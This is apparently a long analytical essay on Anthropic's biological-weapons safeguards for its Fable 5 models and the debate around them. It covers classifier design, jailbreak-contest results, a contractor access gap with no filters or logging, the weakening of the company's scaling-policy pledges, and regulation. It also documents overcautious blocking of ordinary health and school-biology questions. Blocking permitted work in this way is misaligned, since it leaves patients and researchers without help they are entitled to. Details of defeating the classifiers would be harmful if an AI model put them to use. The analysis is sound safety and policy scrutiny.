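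But Anthropic now deliberately trains its models in biology. According to SynBioBeta, Kauderer-Abrams said most of his team's effort goes into training Claude to match or exceed human experts across the life sciences, and that this training has grown with each release since Opus 4.6. He also said it was difficult, because biology often has no single correct answer to train on. If expert skill takes this much deliberate work, Anthropic is creating some of the danger it then has to contain. The models that designed the binding proteins came after this training began, so their success does not show how much they would have learned without it.

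The claim that models learn biology anyway is therefore a strong reason to have safeguards but a fairly weak reason to have a biology programme, which has to be justified by its medical benefits. Amodei's 2024 essay slightly complicates that justification. Explaining why Anthropic talked mostly about risk, he wrote that market forces made many of AI's benefits seem inevitable, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. If he was right, many of the cures would come without Anthropic, and its biology team would mainly make them come sooner, which could still save a great many lives.

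### Whether restrictions can be precise

Anthropic has made its classifiers somewhat more precise. In the company's own testing, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model after the August update. The update mainly helped people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork, whose questions are relatively easy to tell apart from weapons research. It did not open up dual-use topics such as molecular design, so Anthropic's case depends on vetting as well as classifiers.

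Some evidence suggests that the safeguards catch real misuse. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story from September, reported that the company had stopped bad actors from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Such cases support Anthropic's belief that some people will try, but Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects, so it is unknown how many others succeeded.

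### Whether a careful leader lowers the risk

Amodei gives good reasons for his conclusion that voluntary action by Anthropic or any other single company cannot solve the problem of biological misuse. He says the classifiers that block weapons content account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Some competitors also use classifiers, but others do not, and no rule requires any company to keep them. A company could save money by dropping its classifiers while the public bore the risk.

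Anthropic responds by using its position to argue for laws. In his June essay, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers, including biological weapons, and government power to block any model that fails. The same month, Anthropic (2026) published a proposal to require developers to show how they had reduced these risks and to answer to a government agency. Unlike an outside campaigner, a leading developer can tell legislators from experience that the safeguards work and are affordable. This is probably the best argument for a careful company to remain a leading developer.

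The opposing worry is that leading also speeds up the race, because if Claude becomes the best tool for designing drugs, rivals have a reason to train the same skills, and some may spend less on safeguards. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the benefits of leading. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi and had objected to version 3 of the safety policy, read the company's share prospectus as showing that it would not slow down alone. A month later, Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models. This counts somewhat against his reading, although a company can keep developing models that it does not release. Of the empirical claims in Anthropic's case, the one about the benefits of leading has the least evidence, and it would be much stronger if Congress passed something like Anthropic's proposal.

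### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share offering, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law therefore allows its directors to turn down profitable work for safety reasons, but does not specify when they should.

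Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Claude had already helped discover a "molecular machine" that might become a gene-editing tool. Turner also quotes the company's assurance there that "strict guardrails and trusted access programs" are meant to block misuse for weapons "while still enabling positive applications".

Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section on risks fills 93 of the 335 pages, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It is about 69,800 words long, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves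 from lawsuits, so length alone proves little. But Ortutay also reported Anthropic's admission that models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. This matters for biology because the plan to block first and open up later only works if the safeguards are ready before the models gain the relevant abilities.

It is unclear how much money Anthropic makes from biology. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) gives figures for the whole company. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) nonetheless presents curing diseases as Anthropic's plan for showing investors that it can keep growing and make a profit.

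A commercial motive does not make the medical argument wrong, and drug companies have always made money from cures. But every blocked biologist is a potential customer, so profit and medicine both favour looser restrictions, and concern about an attack has to outweigh both. Turner found that Anthropic acknowledges the general problem in the prospectus, which says that defending against AI's wider harms is "to some degree in tension" with a company's normal incentives.

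### What Coefficient's staff could add

The clearest account of why Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio comes from the May conference. SynBioBeta reported that the company wanted expertise in running biotech programmes, including which biological targets to pursue, what type of drug to use against them and how to plan a portfolio of projects. That expertise is closer to the "drug opportunities" mentioned by The Information than to designing molecules. But Anthropic also hired Coefficient Bio's staff, who could equally well help train Claude to design proteins.

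Coefficient's staff could also improve the safeguards. Classifiers need rules for recognizing ordinary drug research, and someone who has spent years designing proteins would know what it looks like. Anthropic consulted internal and external experts when it rewrote those rules for Fable 5, but it does not appear to have said whether anyone from Coefficient took part, or whether any of them work on safety. A job advertisement on the website of the investment firm Index Ventures suggests that Anthropic recruits biologists for safety work separately. The company asked for a doctorate in a field such as virology or molecular biology, or equivalent experience, and familiarity with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

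The stated purpose of the purchase was therefore better drug tools. Kauderer-Abrams said at the same conference that Anthropic needs to put "the same amount of work" into safeguards as into capabilities. Outsiders cannot check whether it does without a breakdown of its staff and spending, but spending on the two could be comparable. If classifiers made up 5% of running costs, they would cost $400 million, the reported price of Coefficient, for every $8 billion Anthropic spent running its models.

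## The objection that the safeguards block legitimate medicine

Anthropic planned to block first and open up later. Users first encountered this plan on 9 June 2026, when the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Within a day, scientists began to complain that safeguards against weapons were also getting in the way of medicine. Anthropic has since fixed much of the problem for patients and students, but much less of it for drug researchers who use the public model.

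### What users ran into in June

On its earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic said it no longer trusted this approach because it worried that well-resourced groups would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become much better at real scientific tasks. Its example was the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. Researchers need to predict how a genetic change will affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's models predicted this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for it. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 pass most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time.

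Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected some of the complaints for The Register, a technology news site. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter was triggered at the start of nearly every session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the word "cancer" alone triggered it. According to the technology site Silicon Canals, reporters at The Verge and Business Insider found that Fable 5 would not answer "What are mitochondria" or basic questions about mRNA vaccines.

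Fortune (2026) reported that much of the anger that week was about a different safeguard, which weakened Fable 5's answers about building advanced AI systems without telling users. Users of the Claude apps did see a notice when a biology question went to another model.

Two tests show that the complaints reflected more than a few odd cases. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer-Health Questions in a Large Language Model* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of putting 500 ordinary health questions to Fable 5 in the first four days after the launch. Of these, 243 (48.6%) fell back to Opus. The rate was 88.9% for questions about cancer, 79.3% for reproductive health and 68.0% for infectious disease. Questions about a patient's outlook fell back 63.1% of the time, but questions about treatment never did. Questions containing the word "survive" fell back 95% of the time.

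Someone asking whether they would survive cancer was therefore among the most likely to get the weaker model, although the answer is of no use to a weapon maker. The classifier seems to have reacted to disease vocabulary. The 500 questions came first alphabetically in a larger set, so the overall rate might differ somewhat for the rest, but the differences between topics are very large.

The other test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, is small and anonymous. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of its 120 multiple-choice exam questions. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between school biology and virology could be chance, but the blocked school biology questions show that the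 filter covers far more than weapons.

Anthropic had said at launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Both tests are compatible with that figure because most people were not asking about biology. The average therefore gave biologists almost no indication of how often they would trigger the safeguards.

### What a blocked question costs

The objection is more serious for medical research, because delay can also lead to deaths. If a model could bring an effective drug to patients a year sooner, withholding the model means that people the drug would have saved die during that year, even though nobody can say who they are.

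Anthropic's own claims strengthen this argument. In its launch post, the company said its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. But the whole process would speed up by less, since a drug still has to go through years of trials.

Most blocked users also got an answer from Opus, so they lost only the difference between the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical document that came with the launch, gives scores for both:

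| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a biological molecule's function from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Biological data problems that human experts failed to solve | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Analysing gene activity in single cells | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| Research questions about patents | 79.8% | 68.8% |

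The gaps range from about 1 to 11 percentage points. That is a modest loss on a single question, but it could add up over a long project in which each step depends on the one before.

A small gap between Opus and Fable helps Anthropic answer its critics, but it also weakens the case for the filter. If Opus is nearly as good as Fable for a cancer researcher, it may be nearly as good for an attacker too, and then the fallback gives little protection. If the gap is large, the fallback protects more but also hinders medicine more. To argue that the fallback protects well and hinders medicine little, Anthropic would need to show that the gap is wider for dangerous work than for ordinary research.

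Blocks were more disruptive for people who reach the model through their own software. Their blocked requests get no answer unless the developer has set up a fallback. In the anonymous test, which ran through Claude Code, each block produced an error message, and one error can halt a larger automated job. A laboratory that used Fable 5 to work through hundreds of papers overnight might have found in the morning that a single block had stopped the job early.

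These interventions also hurt Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### How the filter works

Anthropic's researchers published the basic method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow and restrict. In the paper's example for chemical weapons, the restricted list includes acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals, while the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medicines. Without the permitted list, the classifier tends to block anything that resembles a restricted topic.

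A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes sample questions and answers for both lists. The researchers translate and rephrase the samples for variety, add known kinds of attack, and mix in harmless questions from contractors. They train a smaller model on this data to tell restricted content from permitted content.

In that first system, one classifier checked each request and another checked the answer as the main model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier used the tokens so far to estimate the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate rose above a set threshold, the system stopped the answer.

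A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) improved the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by having the classifier read the question and the answer together. They also split the check in two. The first check, a linear probe, adds little computation because it applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already produces. If the result looks suspicious, a slower and more accurate check follows. The first check can be oversensitive because it never blocks anything by itself.

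Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of this work. The main addition is the fallback to an Opus model. In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

Opus 5 later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that Opus 5 has its own safety checks but does not fall back to another model for biology, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

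According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a paper in a shared folder could trigger a block that the user's own question would not. Anthropic also charges for a blocked biology request even if the block comes before the answer begins, which it says helps disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A scientist whose harmless question is blocked and passed to Opus therefore pays for both the blocked request and Opus's answer, less a credit for some of the repeated processing. Anthropic justifies the charge partly by saying that biology was among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September, but the page gives no rates.

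### Error rates for the earlier classifiers

Anthropic has been more open about the older, narrower classifiers. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a field. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found one. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks it hadn't been trained on. It blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to answer by 23.7%. Anthropic acknowledged that someone found a universal jailbreak in a later public contest.

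The January 2026 version flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and was far cheaper to run. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues also counted attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the first-generation system and 5 in 569,000 on an early two-stage version, less than half the rate. All of them work at Anthropic, so the company was evaluating its own system, but it published figures for both false alarms and missed attacks.

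Five months after reporting a block rate of one in 2,000 for ordinary requests, Anthropic released a model that blocked nearly half of ordinary health questions. The January classifier looked for weapons content, whereas Anthropic built the June one to catch almost all biology, so the extra blocking did not mean the technology had got worse. The critics are right that the overblocking was a choice, and Anthropic could fix it fairly quickly by rewriting the rules.

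### The August update

Anthropic switched on a new biology classifier on 6 August and described it in a post dated the next day. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic said doctors and nurses would also get more help with clinical tasks. Customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer for the change.

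The update mostly helped users of Claude.ai, the main consumer website. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the models, reports that total fallbacks fell by 67% on Claude.ai but by only 7% on the Claude Platform, which software developers use. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on both products and nothing else changed, biology had caused nearly four in five fallbacks on Claude.ai before the update and about one in twelve on the Platform.

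Professional researchers gained less because dual-use topics such as virology remained blocked. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change "a rewrite, not a removal" and repeated a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The 85% is an average over all biology fallbacks, so a virologist could see as many as before even if a student no longer sees any.

Anthropic did not publish how many biology requests fell back before or after the update, or what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Above all, it did not say how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers miss.

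### What an 85% cut can hide

An invented example shows why the missing figure matters. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The filter catches 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 requests. In total, 10,094 requests fall back. The company then retrains the filter and cuts fallbacks by 85%, to about 1,514. Two very different filters would fit that result:

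| | Before | After, filter A | After, filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 1,419 | 1,424 |
| Total fallbacks | 10,094 | 1,514 | 1,514 |
| Cut in fallbacks | | 85% | 85% |

Filter A is better in every way. Filter B lets through twice as many harmful requests as before, yet the company could announce the same 85%. Harmful requests are so rare in this example that they barely affect the total, so the company could report the same figure even if the filter caught none of them.

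The example also shows why users see so many mistakes. Before the update, the filter correctly classified 99% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones, yet more than 99% of the requests it blocked were harmless. Any filter for something very rare will mostly block harmless requests unless its error rate on them is extremely low.

Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for dual-use research. There is no reason to doubt this, since better rules and training data can reduce false positives and false negatives at once. But "generally" is imprecise and could mean 99% of cases or 90%.

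The closest available figure comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that reviewed Anthropic's unredacted assessment of chemical and biological risks. According to IntuitionLabs, the safeguards refused 94.2% of the hazardous prompts in SecureBio's benchmark, so about one in 17 got through. This is useful outside evidence, but finding out whether the August update made the filter better or worse at catching harmful requests would require running the same test on both versions.

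Anthropic cannot count the dangerous requests it misses in real traffic, but it could publish results on a fixed set of test questions, as it did for the 2025 classifiers. It could keep the questions private, and attackers would learn little from a single percentage. The narrower weapons filter still runs on Fable 5, so it might stop a blatant weapons request that the wider one missed.

### What versions 5.1 and 5.2 changed

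Neither later version seems to have changed the biology blocks. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Axios reported that medical and biology questions would have 85% fewer interventions. This was almost certainly the August figure again, because a second cut of the same size would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

Anthropic last updated the biology classifier on 6 August, according to its help page for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The page says that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology questions still fall back to Opus 5, and it mentions drug design. Anthropic does not recommend any of the three models for professional biology research or drug development.

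According to IntuitionLabs, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. If it improved similarly at biology, a researcher who falls back to Opus 5 now loses more capability than in August.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic has conceded much of the complaint. The day after the launch, a spokesperson told The Register that the company had made its safeguards too strict and was working on the false positives in biology. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

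But the company defends launching this way. More than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and it argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. Waiting for a more precise filter would also have delayed the model for people who never ask about biology. This is a good answer to the complaints about mitochondria and giraffes, because patients and students still got help from a strong model, and two months later most of their questions no longer triggered a fallback.

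That answer is weaker for drug researchers, whose work Anthropic still blocks on purpose. Anthropic offers them vetted access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The program opened in September, so for almost three months most professional biologists could not use Anthropic's best model for their own research.

Anthropic justifies the remaining blocks by the size of the possible harm. Whether preventing that harm outweighs the harm from delayed research depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the filter lowers the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a thousand. It then saves a thousand lives a year on average, and would be a mistake only if it slowed medical research enough to cause more deaths than that. If it lowers the chance by only one in a million, it saves one life a year on average, and a short delay to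 a single good drug would do more harm than the filter prevents. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much Fable's blocked answers would add to what an attacker can already get from Opus, other companies' models and published research.

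## The objection that voluntary promises are too weak

Writers on AI safety began complaining in February that the policy behind Anthropic's filters was too loose, though scientists complained in June that the filters themselves were too strict. That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is voluntary, Anthropic's board can rewrite it, and version 3 dropped the promise to hold back a dangerous model if safeguards were lacking. Anthropic also hopes to earn a lot of money from biology, the field whose misuse it is trying to prevent. The objection is strong against Anthropic's promises about future, more dangerous models. It is weaker against the classifiers Anthropic already runs, although for eleven months these classifiers had a large gap that outsiders could not have seen.

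### What the critics of version 3 object to

Most of the criticism is about trust, and would apply even if the policy never mentioned biology. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued in April that Anthropic had let people believe the old policy was binding and had benefited from that belief. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the sceptic evidently had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments later. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

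Hubinger replied in the LessWrong discussion of version 3 that he had said only that the lines were clear, never that they would not move. He added that such policies were always supposed to work by turning into regulation. He now thinks that is extremely unlikely, and said people should therefore expect less of the policies. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls unworkable, but that it should still face consequences for breaking its word.

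In his second post on version 3, Mowshowitz also made a more practical complaint, pointing out that a model does not have to pass any particular gate before release and that Anthropic no longer has to preserve its practical ability to pause. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself. The pause on general releases that Anthropic began in November could test whether it will.

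In GovAI's review, the policy researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say they disliked version 3 at first but now view it fairly positively. They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that admits a high risk and then justifies the release will get much less attention. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks may treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken theirs.

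The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a broader criticism, a statement signed just before the share offering that accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about it.

### The defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, published a long defence of version 3 the day it came out. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the old policy always had an escape clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and lobby the US government to act. So for the 16 months before version 3, the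 pledge to stop already depended partly on competitors. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the pledge was firmer.

Karnofsky's main argument is about incentives, and part of it is about biology. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model crossed the next weapons threshold, people would have expected it to protect the model against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that threshold within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development or coming close to it, perhaps for years. So he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

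This is a good argument for changing the policy. Making it also means admitting that the prospect of a pause was putting pressure on the people who judged how dangerous the models were. Removing the penalty should make their judgements more honest, but less will depend on them.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would work. He says some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity, and most people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm because the evidence on risk is so ambiguous. Firstpost reported that Anthropic gave Business Insider a shorter version of this argument, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

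Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

That justifies dropping the pledge, but not replacing it with so little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would depend on what competitors do, and neither would be very burdensome. Version 3.4 sets no spending minimum and requires board approval only in narrow circumstances.

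### How much of the criticism applies to biology

The classifiers against biological weapons were one of the few things both sides agreed on. Thezvi listed the ASL-3 safeguards among the policy's successes, and GovAI stressed that version 3 did not lower any existing protection.

Karnofsky thinks a written policy helped because, without a public goal, the people needed to put the classifiers in place would have had other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle customers' complaints about false positives, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to run the same filters. But he is also "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the effort, and he does not put novices with biological weapons in the highest category of stakes. If the person who led the rewriting of the policy has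 doubts about its main biological safeguard, critics have good reason to want something firmer than a company policy.

There are also weaknesses specific to biology. Anthropic has revised rules that bear on it shortly before major launches, as the policy's own changelog shows:

| Date of revision | What Anthropic changed | Launch that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it reached the current one | Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections, in May 2025 |
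| 14 May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Claude Opus 4, the same month |
| 26 May 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel weapons | Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 |

Hubinger had cited a promise much like the one Anthropic dropped in March 2025 as proof that the old policy was serious. Anthropic was also warning about the danger while it narrowed its security standard. A forum post from that month, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that someone could use such a model to try to synthesise "something like COVID".

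Anthropic gave technical reasons for these changes. It described the 2026 revision as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' terms. The timing alone doesn't show why Anthropic made the changes. People find problems in a rule when they are about to apply it, but a company that wanted to avoid an inconvenient rule would also revise it then.

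The policy is also weak because it does not specify what happens if the biological safeguards fail. GovAI notes that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it makes regardless of what competitors do. Suppose someone published a jailbreak that reliably defeated the weapons classifiers, and engineers needed a month to fix it. Anthropic might well take the model offline, but the policy would not require it to.

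The clearest failure so far is the gap in safeguards for contractors. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes it using details from Anthropic's August disclosure. Roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on Claude's answers had access to the model without the biological classifiers, and they generated about 133 million exchanges in eleven months. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewed the exchanges. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

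Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message these people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the model. The damage therefore seems to have been small, but that was mostly luck. The gap was still open in February, when Karnofsky was praising the classifiers as a success. But the public learned about it from a Risk Report, a kind of document that version 3 introduced. That supports Karnofsky's view that regular disclosure is useful, although this one came four months after the gap closed.

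Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic follows the new disclosure rules. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that version 3.0 required one within 30 days for certain internal models. The discussion might even have been due immediately if giving a small group of outside customers research access counted as a public release. Both readings are arguable. Anthropic refined the rule in version 3.3, but wording this loose makes it hard for outsiders to show that the company has broken a promise.

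### What the law requires

If the law required these safeguards, it would matter much less that Anthropic can rewrite its policy. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped five worrying uses of Claude for biological research. The physician Céline Gounder responded that the company had done so voluntarily and that there were "no legal guardrails" against such use. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) points to gaps in the rules for AI, the screening of DNA orders, and the federal rules for risky research. She asks why the government has not already restricted dangerous gain-of-function work, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study what it could become.

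These gaps make each other worse. Even with a model's help, an attacker has to obtain genetic material and grow something from it, so compulsory checks at those stages could catch some of what a classifier misses. Without those checks, more depends on a classifier that Anthropic runs voluntarily.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the government to review AI models. He told Bettelheim and Owens (*How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. No federal policy requires such a review for biological risk. Bettelheim and Owens describe the current system as voluntary consultation between AI companies and officials, and suggest that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do more. They also cite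 researchers who say that developers of specialised biological models often release them without basic safety assessments. A law that covered only Anthropic and its main rivals would not apply to those developers.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds deadlines, but it is voluntary too. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards will largely determine whether the auditors look closely at biological safeguards.

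California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. A developer that does not follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This improves on a voluntary policy for anyone worried that Anthropic might quietly switch off its classifiers. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. The maximum fine is also small compared with the cost of running the classifiers.

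Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. In October, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the framework was weaker than the RSP and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Because the two documents are separate, the law may not enforce the RSP's stronger promises.

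New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, does too. Signatories must assess risks including chemical and biological weapons, and send regulators a safety report on their models. That is closer to what Inglesby wants, although the developer still writes the report.

All these rules concern documents and procedures more than particular safeguards. Karnofsky said in February that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections. He expects legislators to find it easier to require what companies already do. This is one of the better arguments for voluntary promises. If several companies run biological classifiers at a tolerable cost, it is hard to claim that a law requiring them would ruin the industry.

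Anthropic's own efforts in Congress have been less impressive than this argument suggests. A draft bill the company had been circulating leaked in October, and it gave the government less power to block models than Amodei had proposed in June. The Next Web reported that under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz called the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, an existing proposal, and thought it might be no better than passing nothing because it would override so much state law. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the wording on state laws.

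In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying the draft did not include everything the company wanted. That may be true, but the test of imminent risk would be especially hard to meet in biology. Government lawyers would have to convince a judge that a catastrophe was about to happen, using the same ambiguous evidence Anthropic had.

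### Whether money has loosened a biology safeguard

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion was astonished that people wrote so much about version 3 of the policy without mentioning money. The commenter wrote that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares, and that Karnofsky did too, through his marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close relative there from serving as an external reviewer of a Risk Report, but the chief executive, who has both, approves the reports.

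A conflict of interest doesn't prove that anyone acted on it, and much of what Anthropic has done in biology suggests that the company didn't. The strict launch of Fable 5 annoyed paying customers, and the August update did little for drug researchers. If Anthropic had been putting revenue first, it would surely have started with the drug companies. The contractor gap looks like a mistake, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that anyone left the filters off to save money.

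Anthropic's change to the threshold for novel weapons is more suspicious, because it came two weeks before the launch and probably made the threshold harder to reach. But Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked far more than before, which is roughly what the policy calls for once a model has crossed the threshold.

Amodei made the general case for Anthropic's good faith in his October reply to Calvin, where he listed costly decisions that included the biological safeguards and support for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the list also included a four-month delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The biological safeguards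 are the best evidence of good faith on the list, because Anthropic could legally have launched with much narrower ones.

The best evidence that commercial aims weakened a biological safeguard comes from Karnofsky. The old policy implied that Anthropic would secure its models against state-backed thieves before releasing one that crossed the next weapons threshold. Anthropic gave that up before it applied, largely because keeping it might have meant pausing while competitors carried on. Karnofsky would answer that Anthropic would also have lost its influence over safety by pausing. He may be right, but the conflict is hard to test because Anthropic believes that its own success makes the world safer. Almost anything that helps the business can therefore also count as helping safety, and the people involved may not be able to tell which motive moved them.

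A commercial motive could most easily influence the decision about whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. Anthropic's own staff make that decision, using tests the company itself calls ambiguous, so a judgement slightly biased in its favour would look the same as an unbiased one.

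## How much AI models help someone make a biological weapon

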